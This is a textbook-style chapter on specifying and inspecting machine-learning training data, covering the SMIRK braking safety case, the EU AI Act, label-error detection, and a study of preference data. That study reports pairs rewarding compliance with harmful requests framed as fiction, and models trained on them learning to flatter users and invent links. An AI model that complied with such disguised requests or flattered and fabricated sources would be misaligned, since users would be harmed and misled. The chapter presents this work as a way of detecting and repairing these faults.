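In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) worked through the same steps for an emergency braking system called SMIRK and published the specification, code and data. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then compares the object with the training data, and the car does not brake if the difference is too large.

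The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its six stages cover the argument's scope, the model's safety requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. Together they produce 34 pieces of documentation and evidence.

SMIRK's range of use is deliberately tiny. It covers single-lane country roads in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The team identified two hazards within it, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. Sudden needless braking can kill too, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. These hazards led to thresholds for the model, and the thresholds led to 20 data requirements under four headings:

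| Heading | Example of a requirement | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Every image shows a road within the range of use, as the car's camera would see it | Reviews of the code that generated the images |
| Complete | Pedestrians appear at distances from 10 to 100 metres and at speeds up to 15 km/h | Plots of distances, positions and sizes |
| Balanced | The mix of pedestrians ensures fairness by gender and age | Comparison with Swedish accident statistics |
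| Accurate | The box marking a pedestrian contains the whole person and is at most 10% too large in any dimension | The simulator's own record of the pedestrian's position |

A matrix links most of the data requirements to the safety requirements they support, so a reviewer can see why those data requirements are included. Some data requirements are easier to check than others. A program can test the 10% limit, but a reviewer has to decide what counts as enough for "ensures fairness".

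The team generated 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures and another 100 with simple shapes such as cones. It used three of the figures for development, two for internal tests and three for the final verification, which engineers from a separate company led. The model therefore faced a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker that it had never seen, much as the classifier faces new hospitals under D6. These are the results on the 208,884 verification images:

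| Requirement | Pedestrian detector alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Identify at least 93% within 80 metres | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss at most 7% within 50 metres | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The anomaly detector brought false detections below the limit but caused many more misses, spread very unevenly across the pedestrian figures. In the published counts, adding it raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 74 to 87 for the woman and from 54 to 2,600 for the construction worker. Almost all of the worker's misses were within 50 metres. If he appeared at that range in about 29,000 images, as the other figures each did, SMIRK missed him in about 9% of them.

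That is over the 7% limit, but SMIRK passed because the limit applied to the average of all three figures. Borg and colleagues single out children as the most difficult group and show that the requirements still hold for them, but they do not report the same check for the worker. None of the three figures used in development wore work clothes, which may be why the anomaly detector rejected him. A separate limit for each figure would have exposed the problem.

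It may matter less on the road than the image counts suggest. SMIRK began to brake at the first possible moment in all 25 complete braking scenarios, four of them with the worker. It still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios that left it too little distance to stop.

Borg and colleagues report other gaps. SMIRK missed 22% of pedestrians who were partly outside the camera's view. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off within 10 metres. The simulated scenes contain only what someone scripts, so they gave the model very few examples of things other than pedestrians. The team leaves open how to write requirements for such examples. The verification images come from video sequences of only three figures, so a Wilson interval that treats them as 200,000 independent cases would be far too narrow.

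### Why requirements are hard to write

SMIRK's team took its list of pedestrian types from the simulator's catalogue, which has no girls and no female road workers. The available data therefore helped determine the range of use, when it should have been the other way round. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues found the same problem in industry when they interviewed ten people who worked on safety-critical machine learning, mostly for cars and telecoms networks (*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, 2023).

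Six of the ten said they had no requirements for the variety of the data or no criteria for when a dataset was complete. One had to collect images "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. A requirement that images contain a road did not specify what kind of road. With so little guidance, teams chose data by habits that had developed over time and that nobody had properly documented.

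Five interviewees said that the safety standards their companies used did not help. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronics in cars, gives acceptable failure rates for hardware. For software, it prescribes a development process but gives no failure rate, although even a carefully developed model makes some errors. Some obstacles were commercial, such as when one developer could not see inside a model because the supplier would not disclose the details.

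Ten interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and the companies' contact persons chose most of the participants. But the questions about darkness and snow are good ones, and the pneumonia example doesn't answer them any better. D2 requires 2,000 images per scanner type because the company needed an initial figure.

A checklist such as *DC-Check* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2022) is an easier place to start. It has questions about data, training, testing and deployment. The data questions cover how the team selected and cleaned its dataset, whether it assessed the data's quality and whether it considered synthetic data. Later questions cover matters that SMIRK's data requirements leave out, such as when to retrain the model. Seedat and colleagues want teams to consider these questions before they build a dataset, whereas datasheets and similar documents usually describe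 one that already exists.

The list has no thresholds, so a team can answer every question and still have an unsuitable dataset, such as one that fails D3. Seedat and colleagues say their questions are neither prescriptive nor complete. The two approaches work best in sequence, because a team can use the questions to think of risks and then turn those risks into requirements.

One of their examples shows why the prompt is useful. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers compared scans of infected patients with a commonly used set of chest scans from people without the disease. Many did not realise that the scans of uninfected people came from children, and the resulting models distinguished adults from children. D4 rules out this mistake, but a team would have written D4 only if it had thought about age.

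### What EU law requires

Two articles of the EU's AI Act turn parts of this work into legal duties for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. These criteria closely match SMIRK's four headings. Developers must also check the data for gaps and likely biases, and account for the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. For the classifier, that setting includes hospitals and scanners that differ from those in the training data.

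Article 15 requires the finished system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and the developer must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and where appropriate the developer must protect it against attacks such as data poisoning.

Neither article contains a number. "Sufficiently representative" raises the same question as "varying weather conditions", and the developer has to answer it with something like D1 to D6.

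Both articles were due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under product safety law. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the Act applies directly to medical devices but reaches motor vehicles mainly through the EU's separate vehicle legislation. The pneumonia classifier would therefore normally have to comply from August 2028, while the requirements for a real version of SMIRK would depend on what the vehicle rules adopt.

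A classifier already in use by then would be exempt until its design changed significantly, so the law gives companies some reason to sell early and change little, which is unhelpful for a model that needs regular retraining.

The Omnibus may make subgroup tests easier. A company that wants to compare sensitivity between ethnic groups needs to know each patient's ethnicity, and data protection law restricts the use of that information. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

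Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that the articles lack. If a system conforms to a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The delay was one reason for the postponement.

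*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final text of the Omnibus sets fixed dates for the duties to begin, whereas an earlier draft tied their start to the readiness of the standards. The duties will therefore begin even if the standards are late again. Outsiders also have trouble following how the standards are developed. In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

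### Conditions that nobody foresaw

A specification can cover only the changes its authors thought of. A company that wrote D1 to D6 in 2019 would not have listed a new virus that causes pneumonia, and more effort would probably have lengthened the list without adding the virus. Its classifier could have met every requirement and still failed in 2020.

The usual reply is that a stated range of use at least marks where people should not use the model. This helps a good deal when the unforeseen condition involves something the range already mentions, such as the scanner's maker. If a hospital buys a scanner from a third maker, that scanner is not on the list, so the company's evidence does not cover it. Software can read the maker's name from the image file and refuse to give a result, even if nobody predicted the purchase.

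The reply doesn't help when the change is in something the stated range doesn't cover. The patients of 2020 were within the range because they were adults with frontal X-rays from listed scanners. Images would also stay within it if a manufacturer changed its image-processing software without renaming the scanner. An anomaly detector might notice such images, but SMIRK's detector also rejected a construction worker who was well within SMIRK's range of use.

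A company can also abuse a stated range by narrowing it to exclude hard cases. If the classifier did badly on portable machines, excluding them would make the specification easier to meet but leave out many of the sickest patients. A buyer should therefore compare the range with its own patients before looking at the test scores.

The automotive standard ISO 21448 accounts for the objection. As Borg and colleagues describe it, developers test the hazardous scenarios they know about, then search for unknown ones and add any they find to the known set. At the end, they estimate how likely the remaining unknown scenarios are and decide whether that risk is acceptable.

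For the classifier, D6 covers some of this search. A new hospital differs from the training hospitals in its staff, software, patients and habits, and a test there includes these differences even though nobody has named them. But ten hospitals are a small sample. If the classifier would do badly at one hospital in five, ten hospitals chosen at random would all give good results about 11% of the time. Hospitals that volunteer for such tests may also be better organised than the rest, and the tests cannot reveal a change that has not yet happened anywhere.

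## Inspecting data before training

Once a team has written its data requirements, it can check a dataset against them before paying for a training run. Some checks take a few minutes, while others need a trial model and a specialist's time. Running the quick checks first saves money and keeps simple faults from distorting the results of later checks. For example, if a batch of X-rays has inverted colours, a search for wrong labels could flag many of them even though their labels are correct.

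### Schemas and ranges

A schema describes what each field of a dataset should look like. It might require a patient's age to be a whole number from 18 to 110, the scanner's maker to be one of two companies, and at most 1% of records to lack a diagnosis. A program compares each new batch with the schema and lists the violations. If a clinic starts recording ages in months, a 40-year-old's age appears as 480, which is outside the allowed range, so the team finds out before training.

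In *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues describe Google's approach to such checks. They argue that input errors can cancel out the gains from a better algorithm, so a company should treat its data as a production asset too. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) explains how the resulting tool, TensorFlow Data Validation, works. The tool drafts a schema from earlier datasets, including summary statistics for each feature, and a person approves it. When new data violate the schema, the person decides whether to fix the data or update the schema. The tool also checks the data that a deployed model receives.

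*Auto-Validate* (2021) measured how much such faults harm predictions in 11 tasks from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. When the schema of the incoming data changed, prediction quality fell by up to 78%. An automatic validator, which uses large collections of tables to infer the patterns that values should follow, detected the change in eight tasks and raised no false alarms. But it missed the change in the task with the 78% drop, so a very damaging fault can still be hard to detect.

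False alarms are a problem in larger systems. If a program checks 200 columns a day and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will raise two false alarms a day on average, and engineers will soon stop reading them. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), which presents a validation system built at Meta, gives the example of shopping days such as Black Friday, when advertising data look abnormal without being corrupted. The system summarises each batch and compares it with earlier ones to separate expected changes from corruption. The paper calls schema validation necessary but not sufficient, because most production pipelines already do some and still have many corruptions.

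A schema also can't detect a value that is plausible but wrong. An X-ray of a healthy chest labeled "pneumonia" would pass, because the image and the label are each valid.

### Duplicates and leakage

An image with 100 copies in the training set counts 100 times in the average loss. Copies can also cause leakage, where the test set contains an image from the training set. The model can then get that image right from memory, which makes the test score too high.

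A program can find exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each file and looking for matches, without comparing every pair of files. Finding resized or recompressed images requires a fingerprint that changes little when the image does, and a program can match edited texts by the word sequences they share. *Data Quality Awareness* (2024) lists duplicate removal and outlier detection among the defences against malicious training data. Duplicate removal would stop an attacker who posted one poisoned page 250 times, but not necessarily one who wrote 250 different pages. An outlier detector may flag rare but legitimate examples, as SMIRK's detector did with the construction worker.

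Information can leak between training and test sets even when they have no images in common. Two X-rays of one patient differ in almost every pixel, but both show the same ribs, old fracture and perhaps pacemaker. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test images come from patients who are also in the training data, and the model is right on 95% of those but only 80% of the rest. Its test score is 83%, three points higher than it will achieve on new patients. A search for similar images could miss this overlap, so the team has to split the data by patient instead of by image.

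### Counting coverage

The next check uses only the information stored with each example. A program counts the examples for every subgroup and label and compares the counts with the data requirements. In the pneumonia study where rates varied between hospitals, a table of cases by hospital would alone have revealed the shortcut.

Subgroups are difficult to check because each added attribute multiplies their number. With 12 hospitals, four scanner types, two sexes, five age bands and two labels, there are 960 combinations. A dataset of 96,000 images would have 100 for each on average, but in practice some combinations would have thousands and others none. The team therefore has to choose which combinations matter, and should already have listed them in its requirements.

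Developers also can't count attributes that nobody recorded. Most photographs have no labels for the object's pose or how much of it is visible. ImageNet-X labels 16 such factors on ImageNet's validation images. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) used the ten factors that had enough labelled images. At a given overall accuracy, CLIP models did better than other models on six of the ten, including texture and unusually small objects, but worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects. CLIP models trained on LAION handled unusual shapes better than those trained on OpenAI's original data, but handled backgrounds and poses worse. Once someone has paid for such labels, a developer who knows that poses matter can use them to choose a data source.

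### Finding wrong labels

Checking every label by hand is slow, so developers use a trial model to decide which labels to check. The simplest method flags each example whose label differs from the model's most likely answer. It works badly when the model is more confident about some classes than others, which is common when one class is rare.

Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) corrects for this. It combines several older ideas and needs only the existing labels and a model's predicted probabilities. Suppose a hospital supplies 1,000 X-rays, 100 labeled "pneumonia" and 900 labeled "none".

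1. The team splits the images into, say, five parts and trains a trial model on four parts to predict the fifth, rotating until every image has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. Otherwise, the model could simply have memorised a wrong label.
2. For each class, the team averages the probability that the model gives to that class over all images with that label. Suppose the average is 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.95 for none. These become the thresholds.
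3. An image counts as probable pneumonia if its probability of pneumonia is at least 0.60, and as probably healthy if its probability of "none" is at least 0.95. If it passes both thresholds, the larger probability decides. If it passes neither, the image is left out of the count.

An image with the label "pneumonia" and a 0.90 probability of "none" shows why the thresholds help. The simple method would flag it, but 0.90 is below this model's usual confidence in healthy chests, so confident learning doesn't. The counts might look like this:

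| Label in the dataset | Probably pneumonia | Probably none | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (100) | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| None (900) | 18 | 582 | 300 |

The team then scales each row so that it adds up to the number of images with that label. In the pneumonia row, 60 and 15 become 80 and 20. In the other row, 18 and 582 become 27 and 873. The team therefore estimates that 47 of the 1,000 labels are wrong and 107 patients have pneumonia, not 100.

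Northcutt and colleagues remove the likely errors before the final training run and give the remaining examples more weight to make up for the loss. Here, each remaining pneumonia image would count $107/80 \approx 1.34$ times and each healthy one $893/873 \approx 1.02$ times, so that cleaning does not reduce the rare class's share of the total weight.

The method found several label errors in MNIST, which researchers had presumed to be free of them. In ImageNet, it estimated that 645 images of missiles had the label "projectile", a large part of a class that has at most 1,300 training images. But a missile is a projectile, so the problem is more with the list of classes than with the labelling. ImageNet also has two classes for the same swimming costume, the maillot. Cleaning the data moderately raised the accuracy of ResNet models, and on CIFAR the method beat seven recent alternatives for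 learning from noisy labels.

#### When correct labels look wrong

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. This assumption is reasonable when labellers confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs. It fails if radiologists mostly miss faint pneumonia, or if one hospital uses a broader definition than the others. A model that can identify the hospital will learn that hospital's definition, and its predictions will match the hospital's labels. The team can make this less likely by holding out whole hospitals in step 1, so that the predictions for each hospital come from a model that wasn't trained on that hospital's labels.

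Shortcuts create a worse problem, because they can make confident learning flag correct labels as errors. Suppose the trial model has learned only the background in the earlier example of 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, 50 of which have the wrong background for the animal. It gives a camel on grass a 95% probability of being a cow. The threshold for cows is the average probability of "cow" that the model gives to photographs with that label, $0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.905$. The camel on grass is above this threshold, so confident learning counts its label as wrong. It does the same for all 50 exceptions, although their labels are correct. If the team deleted these photographs, the background would match the animal every time, and the final model could classify every remaining photograph by background alone. A person should therefore look at the flagged examples before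 anyone removes them.

### Looking for weak subgroups without names

The same trial model can help find subgroups that nobody thought to record. A program groups held-out examples that have similar internal representations in the model, then ranks the groups by the model's error rate. A person then looks at the worst groups to see what their examples have in common. In the animal photographs, 25 camels on grass might form a group with an error rate near 100%, and anyone who looked at the group would notice the grass.

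A search through many groups will also find some that have high error rates only by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of examples, the errors fall at random, and the program forms 200 groups of 50. About five of the groups will have an error rate of 20% or more. The team should check each suspicious group on new examples before collecting data to reduce its errors.

The method also depends on the trial model's representation and on the labels. If the model represents two scanners in the same way, the method will mix their images together. Consistent label errors can hide a weak subgroup, as they hid the misplaced lane markings.

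### What preference data will teach a model

These checks suit data with fixed fields or labels. A preference dataset does not record why an answer was preferred. If the preferred answers also tend to be longer or more flattering, the model can learn to be long-winded or to flatter.

In June 2026, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict such side effects before training. They studied Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that the developers of OLMo 3 use. Their method works as follows:

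1. A model that has finished fine-tuning, but not preference training, reads every pair. A sparse autoencoder, the tool described earlier for separating a model's internal activity into features, records which features are active in each answer.
2. A program groups features that tend to be active together. This gave 814 groups, which serve as "concepts", such as refusal, religious texts or a type of formatting.
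3. Another program sorts the pairs into 512 clusters with similar content, without using the information about which answer was preferred. A cluster about violence can therefore contain pairs that reward refusing and pairs that reward complying.
4. For each cluster and concept, the researchers measure whether the concept is more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and compare the result with the rest of the dataset.

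For pair $i$ and concept $m$, the score in step 4 is

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{(\text{features active in the preferred answer}) - (\text{features active in the rejected answer})}{\text{number of features in concept } m}$$

where a feature counts as active if it occurs on more than 1% of an answer's tokens. If refusal had ten features, and the preferred answer activated one of them and the rejected answer seven, the score would be −0.6. The researchers average this score within a cluster and subtract the average outside it. The subtraction removes general differences, such as the tendency of longer answers to activate more features.

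The 512 clusters and 814 concepts form about 417,000 combinations, so this search has the same problem with chance findings. The researchers repeat the calculation on each half of the data and keep a combination only if the effect has the same direction in both. A combination with no real effect would still pass about half the time, but they also rank the results by the smaller of the two effects, which puts most chance findings far down the list.

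#### How well the predictions held up

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after. The predicted concept changes accounted for most of the variation in the actual changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version of the method starts from a type of prompt, such as physics questions, and predicts how answers to those prompts will change ($R^2 = 0.58$). Many of these types make up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effects are harder to predict.

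The $R^2$ of 0.9 is impressive, but it comes from one eight-billion-parameter model answering prompts from the dataset it trained on. It also covers all the concepts together, so a few large and fairly obvious changes, such as more formatting, can produce a high $R^2$ even if the predictions for rare and worrying behaviours are poor.

The researchers work at Goodfire, which is building the method into Silico, a platform it sells. Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, claims that the method has an advantage over asking a language model to read the dataset, because a language model has to guess what training will teach, but it reports no direct comparison. In the earlier experiment with risky financial advice, a language-model judge did better than methods based on internal activity, although that was an easy case. Goodfire has published its map of Dolci, so outsiders can inspect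 the clusters. A stronger test would be for people with no stake in the product to make predictions for a different dataset before training on it.

### Preference data that weakened refusals

The most important discovery in Dolci was a set of preference pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused. Many of these requests were disguised as fiction, for example by asking the model to play a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer.

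Training confirmed the prediction. Bhalla and colleagues trained three models on Dolci and a fourth, Tulu 3 70B, on a different preference dataset, and all four gave harmful answers more often afterwards. With the same preference data, the rate of harmful answers rose by 6.0 percentage points in Llama and by 1.2 in the smaller OLMo model, so the starting model matters as well as the data.

The researchers tried four ways to prevent a model from learning an unwanted behaviour:

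- Data filtering removes the examples, or single words within them, that most strongly reward the behaviour.
- Inoculation prompting, described earlier, here means adding a request for the behaviour to the training prompt.
- Activation steering adds the behaviour's direction to the model's internal activity during training. The behaviour is then already present, and the weights have less reason to change to produce it.
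- Reward shaping changes the loss according to how much of the behaviour each answer shows.

Reward shaping is easiest to follow in the formula. Let $\Delta$ be how much the model has shifted towards the preferred answer since preference training began, and let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the refusal scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\Delta + \lambda(s^+ - s^-)\big)$$

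where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the shaping. The pair's pull on the model is proportional to one minus the probability inside the logarithm. Without shaping, every pair starts with a pull of 0.5. Now suppose $\lambda=-2$. If the rejected answer scores one point higher on refusal, the bracket equals 2 and the pull drops to 0.12, so the model learns little from a pair that rewards compliance. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the pull rises to 0.88. Reward shaping can therefore strengthen refusals as well as protect them, whereas filtering can only take a lesson away.

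The researchers first tried all four methods on traits they had planted. In one test, they rewrote about 5% of the fine-tuning and preference data to mention goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. All four methods reduced these mentions, but filtering single words worked less well for diffuse traits such as overconfidence. The researchers knew which traits to look for and built detectors from examples of them, so the tests mainly measured how well the methods remove known traits, not whether they can find an unknown fault.

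Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve refusals and was dropped. The table compares standard preference training with filtering and reward shaping. Each cell gives the rate of harmful answers on safety tests, followed by the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | Before preference training | Standard training | 5% of pairs removed | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
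| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 88.8% | 21.7% / 98.8% | 15.6% / 96.0% | 4.0% / 84.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% / 89.6% | 13.2% / 98.0% | 5.8% / 93.2% | 1.4% / 80.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 90.0% | 14.3% / 100% | 5.1% / 97.6% | 3.4% / 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% / 88.4% | 19.7% / 97.6% | 5.0% / 94.0% | 0.3% / 85.6% |

Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping, which gave the fewest harmful answers. But it also made three of the four models refuse more harmless requests than before preference training, and the smaller OLMo model refused almost a fifth of them. Filtering left more harmful answers than reward shaping did, but every filtered model answered more harmless requests than before preference training, without a higher rate of harmful answers. Filtering also kept most of the gain in general accuracy. It is the simpler method and would be the better choice for many developers. The published figures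 are for the best setting of each method, so a developer who has to choose a setting in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

Activation steering worked less well in the larger models. The researchers first steered the model away from refusing while it processed preferred answers, so that training would have to push harder towards refusal. In Tulu, this lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 19.7% to 17.9% and made the model's internal direction for refusal less effective. When they instead steered towards refusal on the rejected answers, to account for the refusals there, the rate fell to 8.8%.

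#### Invented links and flattery about physics

The repairs were much less successful for behaviours tied to a particular type of prompt. These are the results for Llama, with 100 test prompts for each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Before preference training | Standard training | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links in answers about sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for users who ask nonsensical physics questions (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
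| Naming a benchmark from a description without its name | 8% | 25% | 23% |

The best repair for the links removed 9,732 pairs whose preferred answers contained web addresses, but about 85% of the increase remained. The researchers counted a link as invented if an automatic request to it failed. This count may include some real pages that block such requests, but the researchers also inspected links by hand and found that almost all were invented. The repair may have failed because the remaining pairs still rewarded answers that looked authoritative, which the model already associated with links.

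The physics result shows that inspecting data is useful even when the available fix is weak. Scores on standard flattery tests hardly changed after preference training, so a developer relying on them would have missed that the model now praised people for asking nonsensical physics questions. Reward shaping removed less than half of the increase in this praise, and the reduction was not statistically significant.

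The strangest cluster contained requests for comic stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred answers were stories, and the rejected ones were refusals. Removing the cluster made no difference. The researchers then found a much larger collection of such stories in the earlier fine-tuning data, so the model had probably learned to write them before preference training.

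### Why a prediction can succeed when deletion fails

The failed deletions in the OLMo 3 experiment are consistent with an $R^2$ of 0.9, because predicting a dataset's total effect is a different task from finding a few examples responsible for that effect.

Suppose a preference dataset has 250,000 pairs in which one answer is warmer in tone than the other. The warmer answer is preferred in 130,000 pairs and rejected in 120,000, a surplus of 10,000. If tone had nothing to do with the preferences, the surplus would typically be around 500 in either direction, the square root of 250,000. A surplus 20 times as large makes it almost certain that the data favour warmth. Yet any single pair is very weak evidence of this, since the warmer answer is rejected in 48% of pairs. Deleting 1,000 of the pairs that reward warmth would leave a surplus of 9,000, and the model would still become warmer.

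Deleting 10,000 of those pairs would balance the counts but might not stop the change. Warm answers may also be longer and better formatted, and if the remaining pairs reward those features, the model may still become warmer. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress one formatting habit, such as bold type, others such as tables and emojis usually declined too, because many of their detectors responded to style in general.

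Deleting examples also changed refusal here, as it had in the OLMo 3 experiment, where refusal was the exception. In both cases, the model learned much of the behaviour from a limited, recognisable set of examples. Deletion is therefore more likely to work when a developer finds a behaviour concentrated in one cluster than when they find a slight tilt across the whole dataset, though the fish stories show that it can fail even for a concentrated cluster.

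### Faults that inspection cannot reveal

Some traits aren't visible in the data, like the preference for owls in the lists of numbers. Inspecting the data with a sparse autoencoder may not reveal them, because the autoencoder describes text using concepts the model already has. Bhalla and colleagues' autoencoder also captured only about 83% of the variation in the model's activity on Dolci, so their analysis missed some of that activity.

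Other faults involve data that don't exist yet. Before reinforcement learning, a developer can inspect the prompts and the reward but not the answers the model will write. Inspection also cannot recover records that nobody collected. Even a developer who understood the data perfectly could not predict how one particular model will behave under distribution shift, because that also depends on the random seed.

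### Checking the hospital classifier's data

The company with the pneumonia classifier has gathered images from its 12 training hospitals and 10 test hospitals. Using a range check on brightness, it finds that one hospital's emergency department stores its X-rays with inverted colours, and converts them. The patient records show that 140 people had X-rays at both a training hospital and a test hospital. None of these images are duplicates, but the company still removes these patients from the training set.

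The counts then show that the training data violates requirement D3. Pneumonia appears in 10% of the images overall but in 24% of those from one hospital's portable machine, and D3 allows a difference of only two percentage points.

To check the labels, the company trains trial models with one hospital held out at a time. Confident learning estimates an error rate of 2% to 4% at most hospitals, but 13% at one. Two radiologists review 100 of that hospital's flagged images and find that its staff record "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia, which violates D5. If the company had split the images at random, the trial models could have learned to predict that hospital's incorrect labels, and the errors would not have been flagged.

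Finally, the search for weak subgroups finds a group of images in which the classifier misses most cases of pneumonia. The patients include both sexes and come from several hospitals, and nothing in their records distinguishes them from other patients. A radiologist notices that nearly all of the images show a pacemaker. The company had no requirement about pacemakers, so it writes one and starts counting the images that show them.

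## Filtering, rebalancing and adding data

The company with the pneumonia classifier can fix the errors caused by one hospital's overly broad definition of pneumonia by correcting the labels. For the other two faults (the excess of pneumonia cases from one portable machine and the missed cases in patients with pacemakers), it can remove images, give some images more weight, or collect new ones. It can also change how it trains the model instead of changing the data.

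### Rebalancing subgroups

Rebalancing changes how much each subgroup contributes to training. The earlier collection of 1,000 photographs has four subgroups, defined by animal and background: 475 cows on grass, 475 camels on sand, 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass.

Subsampling cuts every subgroup to the size of the smallest. This leaves 25 photographs of each kind, so the background no longer predicts the animal, but it discards 900 photographs. Reweighting keeps them all and makes each photograph from a small subgroup count $475/25 = 19$ times as much, either by multiplying its loss by 19 or by drawing it 19 times as often.

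Both methods give the subgroups equal importance, however hard each one is. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss on whichever subgroup the model currently handles worst:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $g$ is a subgroup and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in it. The "max" selects the subgroup with the highest average loss, and the "min" is a search for the model weights that make this highest loss as small as possible. In practice, the training program keeps a multiplier for each subgroup and raises it while that subgroup's loss is high. If cows on sand have an average loss of 0.9 and the other subgroups 0.2, training concentrates on cows on sand until their loss is no longer the highest.

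If a model's loss is at most 0.3 on each of the four subgroups, its average loss is at most 0.3 on any mixture of them, such as images from a zoo where every camel stands on grass. The formula therefore suits a shift in the mix of subgroups, but it gives no guarantee for cows on snow, which belong to none of the four.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found that group DRO alone does little to improve a large network's accuracy on its worst subgroup. They trained ResNet-50 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, so the network could use gender as a shortcut. Ordinary training and group DRO both reached at least 99.9% accuracy on every subgroup of the training images. By then the highest subgroup loss was close to zero, so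 group DRO had almost nothing left to minimise. On new images, both models were right only 41.1% of the time on their worst subgroup.

The researchers then stopped the network from fitting the training images perfectly, either with a heavy penalty on large weights or by ending training early. These are the worst-group accuracies on new CelebA images:

| | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
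| Trained until it fitted the data | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Heavy penalty on large weights | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% |

A network that cannot fit every example must make errors on some of them. Ordinary training concentrates those errors in the rare subgroup, because errors there lower average accuracy least, while group DRO spreads them more evenly. Group DRO reduced average accuracy by two to three points. The training images were the same in all six cases, so the whole difference between 25.0% and 88.3% came from the training method.

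### How well simple balancing does

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) asked whether developers need group DRO. They compared it with plain balancing on CelebA and three other benchmarks. Waterbirds contains pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. CivilComments contains toxic and harmless online comments, and the shortcut is the mention of groups such as women or Muslims. In MultiNLI, the model judges how two sentences relate, and words such as "never" are more common in contradictions. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method.

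| Method | Subgroup labels for training? | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% |
| Subsampling classes | No | 69.6% |
| Reweighting classes | No | 76.2% |
| Reweighting subgroups | Yes | 78.4% |
| Subsampling subgroups | Yes | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead comes from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and the two subgroup balancing methods scored about 69%. On the other three benchmarks, subsampling subgroups averaged 82.2%, while reweighting them and group DRO both averaged 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI, where the shortcut words appear in only about 7% of the examples. The smallest of its six subgroups has 1,521 examples, so subsampling keeps 9,126 of about 206,000, discarding about 96% of the data to remove a fairly mild shortcut.

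Ordinary training also did much better here than in the 2019 experiments, scoring 79.7% instead of 41.1% on CelebA with the same type of network. This is probably because Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires subgroup labels for those images. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A developer who can get only a few subgroup labels should therefore use them for the validation set.

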